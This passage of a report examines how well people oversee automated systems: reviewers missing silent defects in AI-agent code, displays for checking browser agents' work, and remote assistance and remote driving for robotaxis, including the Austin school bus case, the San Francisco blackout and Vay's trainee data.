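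Courts have another protection that most services lack, because opposing lawyers have a strong interest in finding mistakes. In *LeTennier*, the opposing lawyer read the brief independently and had good reason to doubt it. When a remote assistant approves a car's proposed path, nobody independently checks the approval unless the operator pays someone to review a sample.

### Programmers who missed silent defects

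Programmers increasingly give whole tasks to AI agents, which plan the work, write the code and run it with little human involvement. In many projects, someone is supposed to review the resulting pull request, a proposed change to the shared program, before it takes effect. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Duma and colleagues, 2026) reports that many AI-written pull requests receive no review. When there is a review, other software often does much of it, and people tend to steer the agent instead of examining its code independently.

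When people do review AI-written code, they seem to spend somewhat more effort on it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and reports that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on code written by people. They may have been more careful, or the code may have been worse or harder to understand. The number of comments doesn't measure how many defects they found.

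Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured that directly by planting defects. They asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it passed the check but contained a silent defect. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions and that passing it did not guarantee correct code.

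Participants readily identified the faulty code when the check failed, but they fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with available results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of the participants who went wrong had made some effort. In one task, the agent had to calculate a customer's balance from charges, refunds and cancellations, but its code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it. The table shows where participants went wrong in the 43 unsuccessful tasks.

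| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its work | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Participants had more trouble deciding what to test than interpreting the result. In 29 of the 43 cases, the participant never examined a risk specific to the task. When a targeted check did produce evidence of the defect, participants fixed it in 26 of 35 cases.

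More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong, but some of the extra time presumably went into making the repair.

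Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence hardly changed. They fixed more mainly because they targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better. Berger and colleagues would predict this improvement, but there was no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain some of it.

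A visible failure may also make people more alert, perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 results came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the finding as suggestive.

The 39% correction rate can't be generalized to all programmers, because the exercises were short, the defects were artificial, and success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Many participants were not experts, and one said that they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Their checking still helped, since all 71 defects would have remained without it. The confidence of those who failed is more worrying, because if a manager had asked, they would usually have said that the code was ready.

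Automated checks can create this confidence when they cover less than people assume. Relins and Birks cite tests by Rein (2025) in which AI-written code often passed its automated tests but was unfit for use.

### What a reviewer needs to see

A better display might guide reviewers who struggle to decide what to test. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this idea, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and keeps a detailed record of its steps.

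In the first study, participants used the ordinary record. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this in 39% of cases with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type of summary was tested on different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to task difficulty. Participants' comments also help explain the ranking, as people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process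 looked reasonable. A list of assumptions can reveal that the agent made a choice the user would not have made.

The researchers then built a display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant screenshots and websites, and tested it against the ordinary record. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 with the ordinary record. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either one, and that the small improvement came from rejecting fewer correct answers. They found errors faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the ordinary record.

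With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The extra confidence probably came from the display, which put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's record described as met, even if the record was wrong. Reviewers who relied on the ticks were relying on the agent's own record of its work, much as the lawyers in *Mata* relied on the copies ChatGPT produced of cases it had invented.

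An agent's raw observations may be more useful to reviewers than its conclusions. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The typical error was introduced about a fifth of the way through the run. An AI model did the annotation, and the study involved no human reviewers, so it doesn't show that a person would have spotted the evidence. But it suggests that a tool that searches for contradictions early in a run could help reviewers more than a summary of the finished work.

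Similarly, a remote assistant's screen could show the live camera image and mark the object that the software can't identify. The assistant would then have a specific question and independent evidence for answering it.

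## Remote assistance for driverless cars, 2017 to 2026

Remote assistants for driverless cars already answer narrow questions of this kind, usually within seconds. Most of their employers say the assistants only advise and never drive, but Tesla also lets its staff steer a stuck car at low speed. Much of the public evidence about the job comes from letters that companies sent to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts in early 2026 and from official accounts of incidents.

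### How a car asks for help

Remote assistance starts when the car's software detects a situation it can't interpret with enough confidence. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the example of a driverless truck that comes to an unusual road closure. The truck sends a request to a specialist in Texas or Pennsylvania, who replies with information or advice. The truck acts on the reply only if its software finds a safe way to do so.

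Robotaxis follow much the same steps. Waymo wrote to Markey that the software stays in control of the car while the request goes to an available assistant certified for that type of question. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, the assistant can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and see what the software intends to do. The assistant then answers the question or suggests a path, and the software accepts or rejects the advice. In one of Waymo's recorded examples, the car delayed following a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, and the assistant suggested rejoining the road.

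The software keeps working on the problem while it waits for a remote assistant to reply, and according to Waymo, it resolves the vast majority of its requests before the reply arrives. Waymo's cars also request advice as an extra precaution in ambiguous situations where they could confidently proceed. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as those to check whether the car is occupied or clean.

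At May Mobility, a smaller operator based in Michigan, assistants may also approve choices outside the car's pre-approved behaviour. This combines two kinds of supervision, because the car initiates the call but needs a person's approval for its next action.

The car should remain safe even if nobody answers. Aurora requires its trucks to be able to pull off the motorway by themselves, and Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over if they lose the connection. Latency therefore matters less than it would for a remote driver. Waymo puts its median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. A full exchange takes several seconds because a person has to look at the scene and respond. The greater danger is that the scene changes during those seconds, so the car has to keep running its own checks to protect against that.

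### Early services and the end of Cruise

In 2017 Waymo began testing cars on public roads near Phoenix with nobody behind the wheel. It opened a driverless service to the public there in 2020, and added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. These cars had no safety driver to work out what to do at a confusing road closure, so that job moved to a remote centre. In 2023 an industry group published guidance that distinguished this job from remote control. Aurora says it led the effort to define the distinction.

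Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cruise did not fully disclose the dragging at first. Cruise ended driverless operations that month. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurers' institute IIHS, names this crash and Uber's in Tempe as the two that shut down driverless programmes.

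Pulling over is normally a good way to reach a minimal risk condition, but with a person under the car, the safe choice was to stay still. The software pulled over by itself, so the dragging is not evidence that a remote assistant gave bad advice. If anything, it suggests a use for one, because a rule that the car must not move after hitting someone until a person has examined the images might have spared the woman further injury. The company's incomplete disclosure was a separate failure.

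Federal crash data could easily give the wrong impression of what remote staff did. Teoh and colleagues examined reports from July 2021 to December 2024. The 112 incidents recorded with a remote operator or assistant were all Cruise's, and 37% of them were possibly serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. The 372 recorded with no operator were all Waymo's, and the share was 17%. Waymo uses remote assistants too, so this difference doesn't show that remote staff were involved in worse crashes. The records also don't distinguish someone who steers from someone who gives advice.

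### Seventy assistants and four million miles

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The fleet drove more than four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. There was about one assistant for every 43 vehicles, but this ratio alone does not show how often the cars needed help.

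The figures don't support that conclusion. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours of work a week. Four million miles a week is therefore about 340 miles per assistant-hour. If every request took 30 seconds, an assistant could handle 120 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. An average ride accounts for about ten miles, including empty driving, so this staffing could in principle handle three or four requests per ride.

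The result depends on how long each request takes and what share of their time assistants spend answering requests. The table shows the average distance between requests under different assumptions.

| Average time per request | Assistants busy all the time | Assistants busy a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.9 miles | 3.8 miles |
| 30 seconds | 2.8 miles | 11 miles |
| 2 minutes | 11 miles | 45 miles |

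Requests arrive unevenly, so no centre could keep every assistant constantly busy. The 70 also include Waymo's Event Response Team, whose members deal with collisions, police and towing. Staffing therefore gives only an upper limit on how often people help the cars, and the true rate could be far below any in the table. If the cars needed an answer only once in 1,000 miles, each assistant would receive a request about every three hours, and Waymo might still want 70 people on duty in case of trouble.

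These figures are also becoming outdated. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*), so the fleet had grown by then. Waymo says its cars make fewer requests per mile as the software improves, and that it adjusts its staffing accordingly.

### The Markey inquiry

In February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their cars use remote assistance and how often a person's input changes what the car does. All seven companies withheld the rate, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

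Waymo called the figures trade secrets. It also argued that the raw number of requests doesn't matter for judging its software, because the cars resolve most requests without receiving an answer. May Mobility wrote that companies don't measure requests in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead.

Both objections have some merit, but they are reasons to publish better figures. A company could separately report how many requests its cars sent, how many a person answered, and how many answers changed the car's plan. A regulator could define each term. Trade secrecy is a more serious obstacle because competitors could use these figures to judge how good the software is, though a city could also use them to decide how much to trust it.

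Markey's office treats frequent help as a sign that the cars are less autonomous than their makers suggest. That may be true, but it doesn't make them less safe. Software may request help often because it is cautious, or rarely because it fails to recognize when it needs help. The rate of requests is useful mainly for calculating how often assistants make mistakes. Ten wrong answers in a week is an error rate of 1% if assistants gave a thousand answers, but 0.001% if they gave a million.

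Waymo probably has most of the necessary data. It logs every interaction, checks a sample of them, and measures its assistants on correctness and handling time. An outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audited the programme in 2025 and found that it followed the industry's guidance. The audit covered training and procedures. Waymo has not published how often its assistants are wrong. Measuring handling time may encourage them to hurry, but that would do little harm if Waymo gives correctness enough weight.

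The inquiry also criticized Waymo for employing about half of its assistants in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. No other company in the inquiry uses overseas assistants. Markey's office argues that the greater latency adds risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous level for remote assistance. Unfamiliarity with American road rules is a more plausible concern. Waymo says that it trains these assistants on local rules and gives the most complex tasks to staff in the United States. The best-documented wrong answer came from an assistant in Michigan, but comparing the two groups' error rates on the same types of question would show whether location matters.

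### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so state law required approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. An empty Waymo robotaxi travelling in the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop.

According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four before the assistant replied and one directly behind the Waymo. There was no crash.

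The car had stopped as the law required, and the human assistant's wrong answer led it to move. The stop arms were still out when it drove off, so an ordinary delay would not explain the mistake, though Markey's office suggests that latency may have given the assistant outdated information. The assistant may have had a poor view of the bus or may have answered carelessly. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not determined a cause.

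Every company told Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. How well the safeguard works depends on the type of advice. If an assistant suggests a path through a solid object, the car's sensors can detect the conflict. But the Waymo in Austin requested help because its software was uncertain about the bus, so it had much less evidence to reject the answer.

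A wrong "No" was also a much worse mistake than a wrong "Yes", because it put children at risk rather than delaying an empty car. Waymo could require a second assistant, who has not seen the first answer, to confirm any "No" to this question, or it could have the car wait until the bus moves. Either would cause some delay, but robotaxis spend only a small part of their day around school buses.

### Other school buses

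Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a case in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 in which a robotaxi stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove along its other side, near students who were getting off. The document does not mention remote staff, so it does not show whether a remote assistant was involved in the decision to proceed.

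By late November the Austin school district had documented 19 violations, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from a NHTSA official (Topka, 2025). In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved while a student was crossing the street. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December to correct their software. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the defect affected versions released from 20 August until just before 5 November 2025. The software recall suggests that at least some cars passed buses without a person having given them a wrong answer.

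Waymo said it had finished installing the new software by mid-November, but most of the violations NHTSA knows of happened after that, including the one on East Oltorf Street. On 9 November 2026 the agency opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the remedy was adequate, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

In its query, NHTSA will need to separate software errors from assistants' wrong answers, because the remedies differ. Better detection of flashing lights would prevent a car from driving past a bus by mistake, while clearer images or a second opinion would help an assistant. Better software could also make assistants' accuracy more important. If cars stopped for every bus but still relied on assistants to decide whether they could go, wrong answers would become the main cause of illegal passes.

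In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman estimates that Waymo's record around school buses might be ten times worse than human drivers', but calls this a back-of-the-envelope analysis. Koopman also says that most of the reports come from Austin because its buses have cameras that record violations. In cities without such cameras, somebody has to witness and report a violation, so many may go uncounted. Waymo refused the Austin district's request to suspend service when children were travelling to and from school, which would have avoided the risk while the company worked on a solution.

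### Help after a crash in Santa Monica

Another assistant in Novi responded to a collision eleven days after the Austin case. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and ran into the road between stopped vehicles. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

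No remote assistant could realistically have prevented this collision. An exchange takes seconds, and the car had to brake as soon as the girl appeared. Waymo says it does not design its assistance requests to help avoid collisions.

The help afterwards was still useful because it brought the emergency services and moved the car out of the traffic lane. The girl did not need an ambulance to take her to hospital, so the call probably made little difference to her injuries. A similar call could greatly reduce the harm to someone badly hurt on an empty street, even if the remote assistant could not prevent the crash.

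### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. That day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. They also sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in traffic for an answer.

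Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages during the outage, according to The Voice of San Francisco. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each lasted at least two minutes. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the number of cars may have been lower because one car can stop several times. Some stops may also have been ordinary delays in heavy traffic.

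Even so, people had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the blackout.

A centre can have enough staff for an average day and still fail in this way. Suppose 70 assistants take 30 seconds over each request, so they can answer 140 a minute. If the cars send 200 a minute, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then has to wait more than four minutes. If the waiting cars block junctions, they create more traffic and more requests.

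Waymo plans its staffing from expected mileage and from request rates by city and time of day. Such forecasts work well when cars run into trouble independently, because a busy minute in Phoenix usually coincides with a quiet one elsewhere. But a blackout causes the same trouble for hundreds of cars at once. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

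The surge also delayed answers on the hotline that emergency crews use to reach Waymo. In one case the company took almost an hour to respond to the city.

Answering the requests one by one may not have been enough either. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult when each assistant sees only one car's request.

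After the blackout, Waymo gave its cars information about regional outages so they can cross dark junctions without a remote assistant's approval. This will probably prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a human check that Waymo had introduced out of caution when its fleet was smaller. To judge whether that check was worth keeping, Waymo would need to know how often an assistant had correctly told a car to wait at a dark signal.

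Waymo may not be able to say how useful its assistants' help was that day. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, the company said that without an expert review of each stop, it cannot be certain the help was always necessary for the car to proceed. Most studies of human supervision also lack a comparison with what would have happened without human help.

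At a public meeting in January 2026, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled or give a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo's filing with the state made the count of stoppages public. At a city hearing in March, the company still would not disclose the ratio of assistants to cars or how long the stopped cars had blocked traffic, both of which a city needs to know when planning for earthquakes.

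### Stopped cars in Wuhan

Central systems may have been more to blame for a failure in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. At least 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, the internet company Baidu's service, stopped and could not move, some in the middle of busy roads. Police attributed the failure to a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The Republic noted that it was the first mass shutdown of robotaxis reported in China.

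Some passengers could open the doors and leave, but others were afraid to because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. One passenger, surnamed Lu, was stuck for nearly two hours while trucks passed on both sides. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that the car's emergency call system repeatedly disconnected him. No injuries were reported, although videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.

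More assistants would have shortened the delays in San Francisco, where the cars were working and could drive on once they had an answer. In Wuhan the cars could not move, and extra assistants might only have answered the phone. That would still have helped Lu, who needed someone to tell him whether to stay in the car and to alert the police to where he was.

China responded by suspending new permits for highly automated vehicles and telling local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The pause also affected Baidu's competitors.

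Tandon and colleagues collected public reports of cases where stopping wasn't safe, although operators often describe it as the safe fallback when a car can't reach its assistants. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked its narrow streets. In 2024, several in Austin pulled over because of severe weather but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, one stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance crew. These incidents show that the harm depends on where a car stops and how many others stop with it, but they were selected, so they don't show how often stopping causes harm.

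### Waymo's crash record

Despite these incidents, there is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same urban areas. They left out motorways, where Waymo did not yet offer driverless rides.

Until June 2025, companies had to report even tiny bumps to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report crashes to the police. Counting all the reports from the study period would therefore make Waymo look worse than it was. Teoh and colleagues read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They included doubtful cases, which made the comparison less favorable to Waymo.

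| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Crashes with a known injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Car hit another from behind | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Another vehicle hit the car from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |
| Crashes with a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher |

The overall difference is far too large to be due to chance. The results for cyclists and for being hit from behind are much less certain, and both are compatible with no difference. Only three of Waymo's crashes involved a cyclist.

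Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study, but this is weak evidence about the risk of fatal crashes. At the human drivers' rate, a fleet would be involved in an average of about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, with about a one-in-three chance of none.

The injury comparison doesn't measure only how well the software drives, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the police-reportable crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. This is still a benefit if the empty car replaces one with a driver in it. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers, so software that beats the average driver may still drive worse than a sober, attentive one.

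In its letter to Markey, Waymo also reported that its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas, over its first 127 million driverless miles. The IIHS study is a valuable check on such claims because it was done by researchers outside Waymo, although they too had to rely on the company's mileage and crash reports.

Neither comparison proves that the cars are equally safe in new conditions. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that California banned Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a moving police roadblock. The company then suspended driving on interstates nationwide and issued a recall to correct how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where police direct traffic. A person would often understand a police officer's signals better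 than the software does, but a remote assistant can help only if the car recognizes that it needs advice. If the software has high confidence in its route, the car may drive towards a roadblock without requesting help.

### Why the crash rate does not measure the assistants

Every driverless mile in these comparisons came from a service with remote assistants. No similar fleet operated without them, so the comparisons measure the safety of the whole service.

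Waymo says that its cars brake and take evasive action by themselves, and that remote assistants mainly provide context in ambiguous situations. If so, the low crash rate is a reason to trust the cars but not to credit the assistants. An assistant could still prevent some crashes indirectly, for instance by helping a car leave a lane where another vehicle might hit it. Nobody has published an estimate of how often this happens.

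Crash rates also leave out the assistants' most visible successes and failures. The wrong answer in Austin did not cause a crash, so it is not counted. Crash rates also exclude the ambulance that waited 40 minutes in San Francisco and the passengers who get home because an assistant finds a way around a closed street. The crash in Santa Monica would count the same in the statistics if nobody had made the emergency call afterward.

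Teoh and colleagues recommend that federal reports distinguish remote assistance from remote driving and record who or what was controlling the car just before impact. This would make it easier to find crashes involving a remote assistant, but would not show how many crashes assistants prevented, because prevented crashes are never reported.

Waymo could measure the effect of remote advice directly with a randomized experiment. Its cars sometimes ask for advice when they could confidently proceed, so the company could leave a random selection of those requests unanswered and let the cars continue. It could then compare traffic violations, near misses and delays with and without advice, much as researchers in Dane County compared a judge's decisions with and without risk scores. Because its cars drive four million miles a week, Waymo might be able to detect even a rare benefit.

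When the car should not proceed alone, Waymo could send the same question to two assistants separately and check their answers against later video. It could also simulate what the car would have done without help, as it did for its safety drivers in Phoenix. A question like the one about the Austin bus has a correct answer that anyone can verify afterwards, so Waymo could calculate how often its assistants are wrong.

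## Cars driven by remote drivers, 2019 to 2026

Unlike a remote assistant, a remote driver steers and brakes the car, using slightly delayed video. Vay, based in Berlin, runs a car-sharing service in Las Vegas in which a remote driver brings an empty car to a customer, who then drives it. Tesla's remote staff, by contrast, mostly take control to move a robotaxi that is stuck.

### What a remote driver sees, hears and feels

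Vay's drivers work at a desk with a steering wheel, pedals and three screens. The screens show video from cameras on the car, and the driver's headphones play traffic noise from microphones outside it (Hans and Adamy, 2025, *Learning from Disengagements*). The steering wheel resists turning, as it would in a car. The screens also show the speed, the current latency and the forces of braking and cornering. Blue lines mark the car's path, with an extra metre on each side in case someone opens the door of a parked car.

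These displays replace sensations that a driver in the car gets without effort. A driver in the car feels the force of braking and adjusts the pedal, while a remote driver has to judge the braking from the picture and a gauge. Flat images also make distances harder to judge, and an unnatural camera position can distort the driver's sense of space.

In a companion paper, *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), Hans and Adamy surveyed 19 of Vay's remote drivers. Eleven described braking as a challenge, more than for any other manoeuvre. Some compensated, for example by lifting off the accelerator a few metres before it seemed necessary or by lining up an on-screen guide with the stop line. A driver with more than 3,000 km of practice said that timing the brakes had become "second nature".

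### What a delay of 300 milliseconds costs

If delays in the video and the remote driver's commands total 300 milliseconds, a car travels about 4.7 metres in that time at 35 mph and about 1.3 metres at 10 mph.

The table shows the effect on an emergency stop, assuming that the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second. These are the same values as in the Tempe calculation.

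| | 10 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance with no delay | 8.1 m | 41.0 m |
| Stopping distance with a 300 ms delay | 9.5 m | 45.7 m |
| Speed of the delayed car where the other car stops | 9.7 mph | 18 mph |

A remotely driven car travelling at 35 mph could hit something at 18 mph that a driver in the car would just have avoided. At 10 mph, the remotely driven car would have barely begun to brake by the time a car with a driver inside had stopped. Driving slowly reduces the clear road the car needs to stop and the damage it does if it hits something, but it doesn't cancel the delay.

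Delay also makes steering harder. A driver who sees the effect of a turn late may turn for too long and then have to correct. The US Air Force used crews near the runway to land its Predator drones for a similar reason.

The 300-millisecond figure comes from a simulator experiment by Neumeier and colleagues (2019), *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving?* Twenty-eight people drove with different amounts of delay, and about 300 milliseconds was enough to make their driving worse. The experiment is good evidence that delay matters, but it doesn't establish a safety limit, because people in a simulator face no real danger and have little time to get used to the delay, whereas Vay trains its drivers to adapt to it. The tolerable delay must also depend on the speed and the road.

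Hans and Adamy explain that a remotely driven car can switch to a minimal risk condition without waiting for a command if the connection delay passes a set threshold. This protects against a failing connection but not against ordinary delay below the threshold, and the car may stop somewhere awkward.

### Joining a scene halfway through

A driver who takes over in the middle of a trip also has to work out what is happening. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of traffic on a three-lane road. After each clip, the participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road and estimated their relative speeds. Their placements stopped improving once clips lasted 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

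The experiment studied drivers of automated cars, not remote drivers, and the participants didn't have to drive afterwards. But they watched the traffic on a screen, as a remote driver does. A car at 35 mph travels more than 300 metres in 20 seconds, so a remote driver who takes over a moving car needs plenty of warning.

Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, suggest that a car could give this warning by calling a remote driver before it reaches a stretch of road where it often has difficulty. They accept that when another road user does something unexpected, there is usually too little time to hand over control and the car must respond by itself. They do not settle when it would be safe to hand over control while the car is moving.

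If the car has already stopped, the remote driver can look around for as long as necessary. The danger then is setting off too soon, especially if the car is blocking traffic and other drivers are honking.

### Twenty-five trainees in Las Vegas

The best evidence on remote drivers' mistakes comes from Vay's training programme. Hans and Adamy studied 25 trainees who drove 14,292 km on public roads in Las Vegas between August 2023 and December 2024. Each trainee had a driving licence and at least two years' driving experience. Trainees announced each manoeuvre aloud, and a safety driver in the car took over if they did not do what they had announced, broke a traffic rule or created a possible danger.

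Safety drivers intervened 183 times because of a trainee's mistake, or once every 78 km. At the trainees' average speed of 13 mph, that is about once every three and a half hours. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Reason for the intervention | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reacted too late, or not at all, to a road user or obstacle | 69 | 38% |
| Was leaving the lane | 41 | 22% |
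| Braked too late for a stop sign or traffic light | 35 | 19% |
| Misjudged a light that was changing to red | 14 | 8% |
| Other | 24 | 13% |

Trainees with less than 200 km of remote driving accounted for 27 of the 35 cases of late braking for a sign or light. In 25 of those 27, the trainee had named the sign or light aloud but hadn't braked adequately. Sharper cameras would probably not have helped, because the trainees knew they had to stop but had not yet learned to brake without feeling the car slow down.

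In 32 of the 41 cases where a car was leaving its lane, it was heading left. Many of these cases happened during slow turns. Hans and Adamy suggest that latency, missing physical sensations or a distorted sense of space may be the cause, but they didn't test these explanations separately.

### How quickly the trainees improved

Interventions per kilometre fell sharply over a trainee's first 400 km and then levelled off. The three most common causes, which account for 145 of the 183 interventions, give an estimate of the fall. For these causes, trainees with less than 200 km of practice needed one intervention every 38 km, and those with 200 to 800 km needed one every 290 km.

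Some of this improvement may be due to changes in which trainees were measured. All 25 contributed to the first 200 km, but only 18 drove between 200 and 500 km, and only 16 went beyond 500 km. If the weakest trainees dropped out early, the average would have improved even if nobody had learned anything. Learning probably explains most of such a large fall, and the drivers' own accounts of braking support this. Comparing the same 16 people at the start and the end would show more reliably how much of the fall was due to learning.

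Most of the mistakes were not close to causing a crash. In their companion paper, Hans and Adamy graded the interventions by what might have happened without them. At least 104 were in a category covering minor traffic violations, such as failing to stop at a stop sign, and situations in which others would have had to react, but not with an emergency manoeuvre. At least 22 were in a more serious category that included running a red light and forcing someone else to brake or swerve hard. Only two of the mistakes carried a significant chance of damage to the car, and in one of those the damage might have been major.

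These grades depend on judgments about what would have happened if the safety driver hadn't intervened. A cautious safety driver may have stepped in when the trainee was about to correct the mistake, and Hans and Adamy acknowledge that they can't tell which interventions were necessary. The grades also can't show how a pedestrian or another driver would have responded.

### How far the Las Vegas results apply

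The rate of one intervention per 78 km probably overstates how often Vay's qualified drivers make mistakes, because it comes from trainees. But it understates the risk of remote driving in other ways, because the trainees drove in daylight and dry weather, on roads with a reliable connection and speed limits of up to 35 mph. Hans and Adamy also excluded interventions caused by technical failures, such as lost connections or frozen video. Hans works in Vay's safety department, and the company supported the research.

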